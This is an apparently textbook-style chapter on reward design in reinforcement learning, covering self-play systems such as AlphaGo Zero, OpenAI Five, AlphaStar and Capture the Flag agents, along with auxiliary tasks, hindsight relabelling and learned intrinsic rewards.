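When two learners compete, one of them usually wins, so even a beginner seldom has to search for reward as it does in Montezuma's Revenge. Between 2016 and 2019, DeepMind and OpenAI used self-play to reach expert human level or better in Go, chess, StarCraft II and Dota 2. In the board games, the final result was enough reward because a search turned it into a training target for every move. The video games did not allow such a search, and their agents received extra rewards or human examples. Without these, an agent still learned Dota 2, though slowly, while another learned very little StarCraft and a third learned nothing in Capture the Flag.

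### One result, a target for every move

The AlphaGo program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 was first trained to imitate expert players. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, began with random moves and received a reward only at the end of each game, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe its neural network in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. The network takes a position $s$ and outputs a probability $p_a$ for each move $a$ and a value $v$, which estimates the final result.

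Before each move the program simulates 1,600 possible continuations, a method called Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest

$$Q(s,a) + U(s,a), \qquad U(s,a) \propto \frac{P(s,a)}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $P$ is the network's probability for the move, $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $Q$ is the average value of the positions it has led to. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and the program averages that estimate into $Q$ for every move that led there. $U$ shrinks each time the search tries the move, much like a count-based bonus, but it affects only the search and is not added to the reward.

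The search tries promising moves more often, so its counts are usually a better guide than the network's initial probabilities. Suppose the network gives moves A, B and C probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, but A loses a group of stones ten moves later. The search might then try A 300 times, B 1,200 times and C 100 times, which gives search probabilities of 19%, 75% and 6%. The program picks its move at random using these search probabilities, which provides some of the variety that Tesauro thought games without dice would need.

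After the game, training adjusts the network to reduce the following quantity for the positions that came up:

$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $z$ is the final result for the player to move, $\pi_a$ are the search probabilities, and the last term keeps the network's weights $\theta$ small. The first term moves the value of every position towards the final result. The second moves the network's move probabilities towards the search probabilities, so the probability of B rises from 30% towards 75% whether or not the program won. A plain policy gradient would have made A more likely if the program had played it and won anyway.

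All of this still depends on the reward, through the value estimates. These learn only from the final result of each game, like the $\lambda = 1$ method that did worst in Sutton's random walk experiment, but AlphaGo Zero could average over 4.9 million games in its first three days. Once the values are roughly right, the search uses them to find better moves. DeepMind (2017) describes a loop in which each round makes the program a little stronger, which improves the games it learns from.

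AlphaGo Zero learns its values from real game results and uses look-ahead to improve its choice of moves, whereas Samuel's checkers program corrected scores with other scores.

After 72 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on expert games. It predicted professionals' moves more accurately, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it played the move its network rated most probable. A 200-point lead on this scale means winning about three games in four, so search contributed a great deal to the program's play as well as to its training.

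AlphaZero applied the same approach to chess and the Japanese game shogi. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, calls it the first program to be both general and strong. It evaluated far fewer positions than its conventional rivals, with 80,000 a second in chess against Stockfish's 70 million, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). Tesauro had expected chess to be hard for self-play because a small change on the board can alter the result. Self-play may have worked anyway because a search can follow the effects of such a change move by move.

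### Dota 2 with and without shaping

In Dota 2, two teams of five players each try to destroy the main building in the other's base. Each player controls one "hero", and computer-controlled soldiers called creeps fight for both teams. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or about 20,000 steps for OpenAI's agents, compared with about 150 moves in Go. Most of the map is hidden, and thousands of actions are available at each step. The game takes milliseconds to compute a frame, while a Go program needs nanoseconds. OpenAI trained its agents without search, using self-play, a policy-gradient method called PPO, and a learned value function.

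OpenAI first worked on a version of Dota 2 with one hero on each side. The shaped reward included points for kills and for landing the final blow on a creep. OpenAI (2018) then tried a reward based only on winning or losing. Training was about ten times slower and partly stalled midway. The agent reached 70 on TrueSkill, a rating calculated from game results, while the best agent with shaping had reached 90. OpenAI listed this as a surprisingly good result because 70 was the level of semi-professional players. The size of the gap is uncertain, since the 90 came from the project's best agent and not from a matched run.

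An accidental result at OpenAI suggests that longer training can sometimes replace shaping. OpenAI had used a special reward to teach its agents to slow down their own creeps by standing in front of them. A team member then left a two-against-two agent training while he was on holiday, and it learned to do this without that reward.

The five-a-side system, OpenAI Five, had a much longer list of rewards. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the amounts, including these:

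| Event | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| Winning the game | 5 |
| Destroying an enemy barracks | 6 |
| Destroying a third-tier tower | 4.5 |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 |
| Gaining one point of experience | 0.002 |
| Dying | −1 |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 |
| Each second in the wrong part of the map | −0.15 |

Killing an enemy carries a penalty because a kill also brings gold and experience, and without the penalty the total reward would be too high. The team chose most of the reward values at the start, based on their knowledge of the game, and changed them little afterwards.

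Berner and colleagues modelled the reward loosely on potential-based shaping but note that its guarantees do not apply. For example, a hero that earns gold and spends it keeps the reward, whereas under a potential based on the gold in hand, spending the gold would cancel the reward. An agent could therefore gain reward by earning gold even if that did not help it win.

To limit the distortion from shaped rewards, OpenAI subtracted the average reward of the opposing heroes from each hero's own. In self-play both teams follow the same policy, and without the subtraction both could earn high rewards by collecting gold instead of fighting. If every hero earns 10 that way, subtraction leaves each with 0. Some distortion remains, because a team can still gain reward by growing rich faster than its opponents.

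All rewards except the one for winning were also multiplied by $0.6$ for every ten minutes of play, because heroes become so powerful that late events would otherwise have outweighed early ones. This also made winning more valuable relative to the other rewards as the game went on. A barracks was worth 6 at the start, more than a win, but only 1.3 after 30 minutes and 0.6 after 45, while a win was still worth 5.

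A team game adds another credit-assignment problem, because a reward can come from any of five heroes. OpenAI handled it with a number $\tau$ between 0 and 1, called team spirit:

$$r_i = (1-\tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar{\rho}$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the reward hero $i$ earned and $\bar{\rho}$ is the team's average. If one hero earns 1 and the others nothing, a team spirit of $\tau = 0.3$ gives that hero 0.76 and each teammate 0.06, while $\tau = 1$ gives all five 0.2. In tests, agents learned fastest with $\tau = 0$ at the very beginning, when each hero was still learning basic skills, but values of 0.3 to 0.5 soon worked better. OpenAI raised $\tau$ from 0.3 to 1 while training OpenAI Five, because the goal was the team's success.

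The discount factor determined how far ahead the agents could plan. Berner and colleagues express it as a horizon,

$$H = \frac{T}{1-\gamma}$$

where $T$ is the 0.133 seconds of game time between steps. A reward $H$ seconds away keeps about 37% of its weight. They took an agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and continued its training with horizons from 45 to 720 seconds. The longer the horizon, the more often the agent beat its starting version, although the gains became smaller at the top of the range. With a horizon of 45 seconds, a reward 12 minutes away has a weight of about one ten-millionth.

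OpenAI's researchers concluded that their training could assign credit accurately over 6 to 12 minutes. But the agents in this test received shaped rewards throughout the game, so the test does not show that training on the final result alone would work as well. The longest horizon was not essential, since a second full-scale training run matched OpenAI Five with a horizon of 360 seconds, whereas OpenAI Five had gone up to 840.

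A smaller five-a-side experiment removed every reward except the win or loss and raised the horizon to one hour. The agent needed far more data than an agent trained with shaped rewards, but it reached a TrueSkill of 155. On the five-a-side scale, random play is rated 0, a scripted program that beats beginners about 100, and the version that beat the world champions 254.

This agent coordinated fights well near the end of the game but played the opening badly. That would be consistent with learning that had not yet spread from the final result back to the opening. OpenAI's system split each game into segments of 256 steps, or 34 seconds, for training. Only the last of about 80 segments contained the win or loss, so the agent had to learn from value estimates in all the others.

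OpenAI Five, trained for ten months with the shaped reward, beat the world champions 2–0 in April 2019. OpenAI had expected to need new methods, such as agents that plan at several levels, but reported that it mainly needed greater scale.

### Evolving a reward for Capture the Flag

DeepMind's Capture the Flag agents played much shorter games, in a modified version of the shooter Quake III Arena. Each team tries to take the flag from the other team's base and carry it home, which counts as a capture only if its own flag is at its base. Players can "tag" opponents to send them back to their base. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. The map is different in every game, and the agents see only screen pixels.

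Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, first trained an agent by self-play with a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, but it learned nothing. An agent rewarded with the game's own points, such as 6 for capturing a flag and 1 for picking it up, did learn, but its performance levelled off below that of strong human players.

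These points are only somebody's guess at what helps a team win. To improve on them, Jaderberg and colleagues gave each agent an internal reward $w(\rho_t)$, a table of weights for 13 game events, and optimised two things at once:

$$J_{\text{inner}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, w(\rho_t)\Big], \qquad J_{\text{outer}} = \mathbb{P}(\text{the agent's team wins})$$

Reinforcement learning improves the policy on the internal reward, while evolution improves the weights by their effect on winning. The process ran on a population of 30 agents:

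1. Each agent starts with its own random weights for the 13 events and learns from games with and against the others.
2. From time to time, the program compares an agent with another from the population. An agent that is clearly less likely to win copies the other's policy, reward weights and learning settings.
3. Each copied weight or setting then has a small chance of changing, usually by 20% up or down. At least 1,000 games follow before the next change.

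Wins and losses alone could guide the evolution, even though the self-play agent had learned nothing from them. Evolution was probably easier because it involved adjusting only 13 weights and a few settings, which could be evaluated by the results of many games without working out which actions had mattered.

The method still used human knowledge, because people chose the 13 events and whether each started as a reward or a penalty. Later changes only scaled the weights, so a reward could never turn into a penalty.

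The best weights changed during training, so a fixed table of points could not have matched them throughout. Early on, agents received a large internal reward for picking up the enemy flag. This reward later shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for conceding a capture doubled.

A side experiment shows how much the evolved rewards contributed. In matches with no opponents on unfamiliar maps, pairs of agents from a population trained on the game's points scored 14 flags per match. When evolved weights replaced those points and nothing else changed, pairs scored 23. Adding a network that worked at two speeds, for quick reactions and longer plans, raised the score to 37. In full games, pairs of the final agents captured an average of 16 more flags than pairs of human players. After 12 hours of practice, two professional game testers won only a quarter of their games.

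### Rewards for resembling human play in StarCraft II

StarCraft II players gather resources, build bases and command armies. A game lasts about ten minutes, and DeepMind's agent AlphaStar had roughly $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step. Its extrinsic reward was 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, with no discount. The main difficulty was exploration. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) explain in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that an agent that has learned to fight with ground units does worse at first if it builds aircraft and uses them clumsily. The agent is very unlikely to discover by chance the thousands of steps that would make aircraft worthwhile.

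AlphaStar therefore began by imitating 971,000 human games, and during reinforcement learning it received a penalty for moving away from the imitated policy. It also earned *pseudo-rewards* for following a strategy taken at random from a human game. One pseudo-reward compared the agent's first 20 units and buildings with the human player's, using the edit distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sequence into the other. Another compared everything the agent and the human player had made during the game, using the Hamming distance, which is the number of entries that differ between two lists. Vinyals and colleagues switched on each type of pseudo-reward with a probability of 25% and gave each its own value function.

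These pseudo-rewards measure neither progress nor novelty. They lead the agent to try strategies that some person has found worth trying, and the win or loss then shows whether the strategy worked. Vinyals and colleagues tested each use of human data in a simplified setting with one map and one of the game's three races:

| Training | Elo rating |
| --- | --- |
| No human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
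| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for leaving human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with human strategies to follow as well | 1,540 |

The game's "very easy" built-in opponent has a rating of 418, and a player that never acts has 0. Self-play without human data produced an agent rated well below the very easy opponent. Starting from human play helped a great deal, but without the penalty that keeps the agent close to its human examples, reinforcement learning then added only 84 points.

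Other parts of AlphaStar improved credit assignment. During training, its value function could also see the opponent's hidden units. In a test against fixed opponents, this raised the average win rate from 22% to 82%, probably because many results look like luck to a value function that cannot see the army that decided them. AlphaStar also used an "upgoing" return:

$$G^U_t = \begin{cases} r_t + G^U_{t+1} & \text{if } Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}) \ge V(s_{t+1}) \\ r_t + V(s_{t+1}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

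The return follows the actual game for as long as the agent's next action is at least as good as expected. At the first action that is worse than expected, it switches to the value estimate. So if an agent launches a strong attack and loses the game through a blunder a minute later, the attack gets credit for the position it created and no blame for the blunder. Adding this return raised the win rate from 73% to 82%.

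The full system, playing all three races, ranked above 99.8% of human players on the game's official server, compared with 84% after imitation alone.

### Keeping the opponents evenly matched

As in backgammon, self-play keeps an agent's chance of winning near one half, where a result is most informative. (The agent's win rate then says nothing about its progress, which is why all these projects used separate ratings.)

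In games like StarCraft, strategy A may beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. An agent that plays only its latest copy can cycle through such strategies and forget how to beat the ones it no longer faces. In AlphaStar's tests, pure self-play gave a rating of 1,519, but the agent's lowest win rate against its own past versions averaged 46%. Playing all past versions equally often raised that average to 69% but gave a rating of only 1,143, because the agent wasted many games on opponents it nearly always beat. Mixing self-play with selected past opponents gave a rating of 1,540 and an average lowest win rate of 71%.

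OpenAI Five played 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. Each older version had a score that determined how often it was chosen. The score fell whenever the current agent beat that version, so the agent gradually stopped playing versions that were no longer challenging.

Capture the Flag and StarCraft used explicit formulas. If $x$ is the agent's estimated chance of beating an opponent, Jaderberg and colleagues chose that opponent with a probability proportional to

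$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-0.5)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \sigma = \tfrac{1}{6}$$

Vinyals and colleagues used two weightings, $x(1-x)$ to favor evenly matched opponents and $(1-x)^p$ to favor the hardest ones. The first two weightings in the table are each scaled to equal 1 for an equal opponent, and the third uses $p = 1$.

| Chance of winning | Capture the Flag | StarCraft, even | StarCraft, hardest |
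| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| 95% | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.05 |

The quantity $x(1-x)$ is also the variance of a result scored as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, so it is zero when the outcome is certain.

AlphaStar's main agents normally used the hardest-first weighting, because an agent with a good average can still lose every game to one opponent. To find such weaknesses, Vinyals and colleagues also trained "exploiters" only to beat the main agents or the whole collection of players. An exploiter with less than a 20% chance of beating a main agent could practise on that agent's earlier versions, using the even weighting, until its chances improved. Exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824.

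### Why did the win signal work in Dota 2 and fail in Capture the Flag?

Both agents trained only on the results of games against themselves, so evenly matched opponents cannot explain the difference. The experiments differed in many other ways, and neither team tested which ones mattered, so the following is inferred from the published settings.

| | Dota 2, five a side | Capture the Flag |
| --- | --- | --- |
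| Steps per game | About 20,000 | 4,500 |
| Discount factor | 0.99996 | 0.99 |
| Weight of the result at the first step | 45% | $2 \times 10^{-20}$ |
| Input | About 16,000 numbers | 84 × 84 pixels |
| Possible results | Win or loss | Win, loss or draw |
| Map | Always the same | New in each game |

The discount factor seems the most likely cause. At 15 steps a second, even an action one minute before the end of a Capture the Flag game received about 0.01% of the final reward. The same discount factor did little harm to agents that earned points throughout the game. OpenAI had lengthened the horizon specifically for its win-or-loss run. At the start of a game, the 180-second horizon from its shaped runs would have discounted the final result to less than a millionth of its value. Training the Capture the Flag agent again with a discount factor near 1 would test this explanation, but Jaderberg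 and colleagues report no such run.

Draws may also have mattered. To score, a beginner has to cross an unfamiliar maze, touch the enemy flag and find its way back. If neither side scores, the game is a draw and the reward is 0. Two equal beginners could then play thousands of games without learning anything, as in the lock before its first success. By contrast, a game of Dota 2 continues until one team loses its main building, and the creeps march towards the enemy base whatever the heroes do.

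OpenAI also made learning easier for its agents. They received positions, health and other facts as numbers, while the Capture the Flag agents had to learn to interpret pixels. Scripts bought the OpenAI agents' equipment. OpenAI also varied the heroes' starting strength from game to game, partly to make the agents more likely to find rewards by chance that otherwise took a long, exact series of actions.

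OpenAI's small-scale experiments also used more data per update, typically 122,880 steps with five heroes acting at each step, compared with 3,200 steps in Capture the Flag. A larger batch averages out more of the noise in a reward that isn't tied to individual actions.

AlphaStar's test without human data suggests that a long horizon is not enough. The agent did not discount future rewards and received lists of units instead of raw pixels, yet it remained weaker than the easiest built-in opponent. A StarCraft player loses only when all its buildings are gone, and two beginners may rarely destroy each other's bases, as in the endless random games Tesauro had warned about.

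## Side tasks and learned rewards, 2009 to 2022

OpenAI added its shaped rewards for Dota 2 to the total that the policy maximised, so each could draw the agent away from winning. Extra signals can also help less directly, by training the network to recognise useful features while the policy follows the extrinsic reward alone, or by training separate policies that gather experience for the main one. A program can also search for a different reward for the main policy and judge each candidate by how well the agent trained on it does at the original task, as an evolutionary algorithm did in Capture the Flag.

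Side tasks that only train features or gather data leave the main policy's objective unchanged, so a badly chosen one mostly wastes time. A replacement reward changes that objective, and the reward's quality is limited by the search that found it.

### Side tasks that train the network's features

An agent that sees only pixels has to learn to recognise apples, doors and enemies before it can tell which of them matter. If rewards are rare, it has little to learn this from. In *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016) created the UNREAL agent by adding side tasks to A3C, a policy-gradient method that runs many copies of an agent in parallel and also learns a value function. The policy, value function and side tasks share much of one network, so features learned for one are available to the others.

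In *pixel control*, the agent divides the centre of its view into a grid of 20 by 20 cells. For each cell, it uses Q-learning to estimate which actions would change the picture there most. The agent never acts on these estimates, but learning them makes the network represent what its actions affect.

In *reward prediction*, the network takes three successive frames and predicts whether the next reward will be positive, negative or zero. Half the training examples come just before a reward, however rare rewards are. If one step in 500 brings a reward, this raises the number of rewards in 1,000 examples from about two to 500. A value function trained on these examples would greatly overestimate reward, but the agent does not use the reward predictions to choose actions.

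The third addition gives the value function extra training on stored experience, without favouring rewarded steps. The program minimises a weighted sum of all the errors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{A3C}} + \lambda_{\text{VR}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{VR}} + \lambda_{\text{PC}}\sum_{c}\mathcal{L}^{(c)}_{Q} + \lambda_{\text{RP}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{RP}}$$

Here VR stands for value replay, PC for pixel control with one term for each cell $c$, and RP for reward prediction.

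Jaderberg and colleagues tested UNREAL on 13 levels of Labyrinth, a three-dimensional game in which the agent collects fruit, finds its way through mazes or tags opponents. On average, UNREAL reached A3C's best score in about a tenth as many steps. Its mean final score was 87% of an expert human's, compared with 54% for A3C. The median was 92%, compared with 45% for A3C, so their claim that UNREAL more than doubled A3C's performance is true only of the median.

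On three maze levels, a network that learned to reproduce its input image as a side task improved faster at first than plain A3C but ended with lower scores. Jaderberg and colleagues suspect that this task put too much emphasis on walls and floors and too little on the small, rarely visible objects that carried rewards. Learning to predict changes in the image worked better than reproducing it, and learning to control those changes worked best.

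UNREAL still depends on finding rewards. It stores only its last 2,000 steps, and if none of them brought a reward, reward prediction has no rewarded examples to replay. Pixel control continues to improve the features, but the agent does not act on the pixel-control policy, so the task does little to help it reach new states.

### Separate policies that gather data

In *Learning by Playing*, Riedmiller, Hafner and colleagues (2018) let the agent act on its side tasks. Their method, Scheduled Auxiliary Control, gives each auxiliary reward its own policy. One policy might learn to touch a block, another to move it, and another to bring two blocks close together. The main policy learns only from the extrinsic reward.

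In one task, a simulated robot arm had to stack one block on another. The extrinsic reward was 1 while the upper block touched another object but not the robot or the ground, and 0 otherwise. An arm that moves at random will almost never earn this reward. Each episode had 360 steps, and a scheduler chose which policy controlled the arm in each half. If the policy for moving a block went first, it left the hand near the block, so the next policy had a better chance of lifting or stacking it.

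Every policy learned from all the data, whichever policy had collected it. This requires *off-policy* learning, which can evaluate one policy from actions that another chose. If the touching policy knocked a block into place by accident, the stacking policy could learn from it.

The simplest scheduler chose policies at random. A learned one chose policy $k$ with a probability proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\bar{R}_k}{\eta}\right)$$

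where $\bar{R}_k$ is the average extrinsic return that recently followed this choice and $\eta$ controls how strongly the scheduler prefers the best one. Before the first success all these averages are zero, so this scheduler also starts by choosing at random.

With random scheduling, the agent learned to stack after about 5,000 episodes on each of 36 simulated arms, or 900 hours of robot time in total. It learned faster with the learned scheduler. Riedmiller and colleagues also tested an agent that trained all the policies but let only the main one act, so the side tasks could improve its features but not contribute data. This agent learned later and much less reliably, and a standard method without side tasks learned nothing.

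The learned scheduler mattered more in a harder task, where the arm had to open a box and put two blocks inside. Only the agent with the learned scheduler managed to put in both, while the agent with random scheduling learned to put in one. Using the method, a real arm with simplified controls learned to lift a block in about 1,200 episodes, or ten hours, and then succeeded in all of about 50 test trials.

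These side rewards still required some knowledge of the task, because someone had to decide that moving blocks and bringing them together would be useful. *Simple Sensor Intentions for Exploration* (Hertweck, Riedmiller and colleagues, 2020) replaced them with rewards for changing sensor readings, such as the average position of a colour in the camera image. With these rewards, one real robot took about six days to learn from camera images how to lift a block, and another took about three days to learn how to swing a ball on a string into a cup. In simulation, learning to lift was faster with a hand-designed shaping reward, but computing that reward required the block's position, which a real robot would have to estimate.

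Side rewards can have loopholes too. Hertweck and colleagues rewarded an agent when a colour moved in one direction in the camera image, but did not penalise it when the colour moved back. The agent learned to wave its gripper in front of the camera, hiding and revealing the block. The simulated cyclist had gone in circles for the same reason. The mistake filled the training data with waving and little lifting, but it could not make waving worthwhile to the main policy, which had its own reward.

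### Learning from the goal the agent did reach

An agent can also learn more from the episodes it has already played. A hockey player who misses the net to the right has learned how to hit a net placed further to the right. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea to a policy that takes a goal as part of its input. After each episode, the program stores the steps twice, once with the original goal and once with the state the agent actually reached as the goal.

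Suppose four switches in a row are each off (0) or on (1), and each action flips one of them. The agent starts at 0000, and its goal is 1111. Each flip gives a reward of 0 if the row then matches the goal and −1 otherwise. The agent makes four flips and ends at 1001.

| Row before | Switch flipped | Row after | Reward for goal 1111 | Reward for goal 1001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0000 | First | 1000 | −1 | −1 |
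| 1000 | Third | 1010 | −1 | −1 |
| 1010 | Third | 1000 | −1 | −1 |
| 1000 | Fourth | 1001 | −1 | 0 |

With the original goal, every flip has the same reward, so the agent cannot tell from the episode which flips were useful. With 1001 as the goal, the last flip succeeds. The agent was at 1000 twice, so Q-learning can compare the two flips it made there. Without discounting, flipping the fourth switch has a value of 0, while flipping the third has a value of −2, because the agent must undo that flip before it can finish. From many such examples, the network can learn to flip a switch that differs from the goal, whatever the goal is.

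DQN solved this task for rows of up to 13 switches without the relabelled episodes, and up to 50 with them. A row of 50 switches has about $10^{15}$ possible states. Andrychowicz and colleagues note that a novelty bonus would not help much, because there are too many states to visit.

Andrychowicz and colleagues also used a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck to a place beyond the arm's reach, and lift a box to a point in the air. The reward depended only on whether the object was at its target. An ordinary learner failed at all three tasks, and a count-based bonus led to some progress only on sliding. Relabelling solved all three almost perfectly. It worked best with four or eight alternative goals for each step, taken from states the agent reached later in the same episode. For the lifting task, half the training episodes began with the box already in the gripper, though they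 later found this unnecessary if they sometimes placed the target on the table.

Relabelling helped even when the designers cared about only one target, but the agent learned faster if they varied the target during training. A reward based on the distance to the target did much worse. None of the versions they tried solved any of the tasks, with or without relabelling. In some runs the agent learned not to touch the box, because a clumsy push could move it the wrong way and cost reward. (They had replaced the success reward with the distance reward, so the guarantee for potential-based shaping did not apply.)

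The method requires a task in which the agent can learn about reaching its intended goal from the outcomes it reaches by accident. Moving a box to a target position meets this condition. In chess, a program could relabel a lost position as its goal, but learning to reach that position would teach it little about winning. The method has lasted where the condition holds. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025), a guide to reinforcement learning for industrial processes, still presents it as a remedy for sparse rewards.

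### The best reward for a limited learner

If an agent had unlimited time to learn, its designer could give it the extrinsic reward and wait. A real agent has limited time, and a different reward may lead it to do better by the designer's own measure. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, defined the *optimal reward* accordingly:

$$r^{*} = \arg\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}\big[F(h_r)\big]$$

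Here $h_r$ is the agent's whole history while it learns from reward $r$, and $F$ is the designer's score for that history, called fitness. The average is over the environments the agent may face. The best reward therefore depends on the agent as well as the task.

The first example, the hungry-thirsty world, is a 6-by-6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Eating relieves the agent's hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds 1 to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but the agent cannot eat while thirsty, and thirst returns with a probability of 10% at each step. The agent used Q-learning and lived for 75,000 steps, and the food and water moved only between lives.

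Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 rewards, each of which gave one number to every combination of hunger and thirst. This was the best:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The reward gave a hungry agent a small penalty, 0.04, for also being thirsty, although thirst does not appear in the fitness score. Every reward that did better than the best one based on fitness alone penalized thirst, but when the penalty was too large, the agent drank so much that it ate too little.

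The simplest reward, positive for eating and zero otherwise, did very badly. Singh and colleagues suggest that, because it had no negative values, the agent's starting estimates were not optimistic enough to encourage exploration. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis developed the general point that a well-designed internal reward can make up for an agent's limitations.

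In a second experiment the food was inside boxes, and none appeared during the first 10,000 steps of the agent's life. The best of 54,000 reward functions favoured opening boxes even when they were empty. Agents with this reward function practised opening boxes and were ready when the food appeared. The search for high fitness had thus produced something like curiosity limited to boxes.

Testing each candidate reward required simulating many agent lifetimes. This was feasible for a reward defined by four numbers in a small grid, but not for one that depends on the pixels of a video game.

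### Learning a reward by gradient

Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, replaced the search with small adjustments during a single training run. A second neural network, with adjustable numbers $\eta$, gives the agent a learned reward at every step. The policy follows the sum of the extrinsic and learned rewards, but the second network changes only to increase the extrinsic return. Each round has two updates:

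$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha\,\nabla_\theta J^{\text{ex}+\text{in}}(\theta)$$

$$\eta' = \eta + \beta\;\nabla_{\theta'} J^{\text{ex}}(\theta')\;\nabla_\eta\,\theta'$$

The first is an ordinary policy-gradient step, where "ex" stands for the extrinsic reward and "in" for the learned one. The second uses the chain rule. The factor $\nabla_\eta\theta'$ measures how a different learned reward would have changed the new policy, and $\nabla_{\theta'}J^{\text{ex}}$ measures how that change in the policy would affect the extrinsic return. Suppose picking up a key gives no extrinsic reward, but the agent scores more in episodes where it has a key. A higher learned reward for the key would have made the agent more likely to pick it up, which would have raised the extrinsic return, so the method increases that learned reward.

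Adding the learned reward improved the program's performance in all 15 Atari games, and by more than 10% in nine of them. The comparison favoured the new method, because Zheng and colleagues tried up to 24 combinations of settings for it in each game and kept the best, but left the original program on its default settings. In a second test, they used five simulated robots that received their accumulated reward every 20 steps, and did not tune the method separately for each task. The learned reward improved the performance of four robots and worsened that of the fifth, a four-legged one called Ant.

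Until the agent finds its first extrinsic reward, the update to the learned reward's parameters $\eta$ is zero. The method also evaluates a learned reward only by its effect on the next policy update, so a reward that encourages exploration scores poorly if it lowers extrinsic reward now, even if what the agent learns would help it later.

In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019) judged a learned intrinsic reward by the agent's total extrinsic reward over a lifetime of many episodes. They trained one reward network over many lifetimes and started each lifetime with a new random policy. In one task, the agent had to fetch a key before it could open any of three boxes, whose rewards changed between lifetimes. An agent trained on the extrinsic reward never learned to open a box. With the learned reward, a new agent learned to fetch the key, try the boxes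 with uncertain rewards and then keep choosing the best one.

That reward had been trained over many lifetimes in which the agent needed a key, so the discovery had happened during that earlier training. Methods that transferred the policy itself could be even faster as long as nothing changed, but the learned reward transferred better to new kinds of agent. In a version of the task without the key, it still helped after Zheng and colleagues reversed the movement commands, because it depended on where the agent went rather than which command it chose.

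### Aligning two gradients

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards*, proposed to adjust event weights like those in Capture the Flag by gradient, with a single agent in place of an evolving population. The designer lists events $\rho$, such as eating an apple, and the agent's reward is a weighted sum of the events at each step:

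$$R^{\text{in}}(s,a) = w\cdot\rho(s,a)$$

The policy follows only this reward. To choose the weights, the program computes two policy gradients from the same experience, one for each kind of return:

$$z_{\text{ex}} = \nabla_\theta J^{\text{ex}}(\theta), \qquad z_{\text{in}} = \nabla_\theta J^{\text{in}}(\theta)$$

Wang and colleagues call these gradients "motivations", since each is the direction in which its reward would push the policy. If they point the same way, an agent that improves its weighted reward should also improve its extrinsic one. The program would ideally maximise the cosine of the angle between them, but Wang and colleagues replace that with a quantity that is easier to compute:

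$$J_o = z_{\text{ex}}\cdot z_{\text{in}} - \beta\,\lVert z_{\text{in}}\rVert$$

Suppose a policy has two parameters that control how strongly the agent heads for apples and for poison. Counting apples alone gives the gradient (1, 0), and counting poison alone gives (0, 1). The extrinsic gradient $z_{\text{ex}}$ is (2, −2), because apples raise the extrinsic reward and poison lowers it. If both events start with a weight of 1, $z_{\text{in}}$ is (1, 1), which is perpendicular to $z_{\text{ex}}$. The first term of $J_o$ then raises the apple weight and lowers the poison weight at equal rates. Once the weights are in the ratio 1 to −1, $z_{\text{in}}$ points in the same direction as $z_{\text{ex}}$.

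The replacement differs from the angle, though, because changing the weights from (1, −1) to (2, −2) leaves the angle at zero but doubles $J_o$. In the experiments, Wang and colleagues describe the last term as a penalty on the distance between the weights and their starting values. That penalty would keep the weights from growing without limit, but it differs from $\lVert z_{\text{in}}\rVert$.

They also state a theorem that maximising $J_o$ solves the original problem of finding the weights that lead to the highest extrinsic return. The proof covers a single policy update from $\theta$ to $\theta'$ and uses the extrinsic gradients at $\theta$ and $\theta'$ interchangeably, which is approximately right only if the update is small. It therefore supports a much weaker claim, that changing the weights this way tends to make the next small update better. Apart from this substitution, the weight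 update uses the same chain rule calculation that Zheng and colleagues had used, applied to a short list of weights.

### One small world for each obstacle

Wang and colleagues tested the method in three grids of 5 by 5 squares, each meant to represent one obstacle.

| World | Intended obstacle | Extrinsic reward | Listed events |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Foraging | Delay | 1 for an apple, −1 for poison, both 10 steps late | Eating an apple, eating poison |
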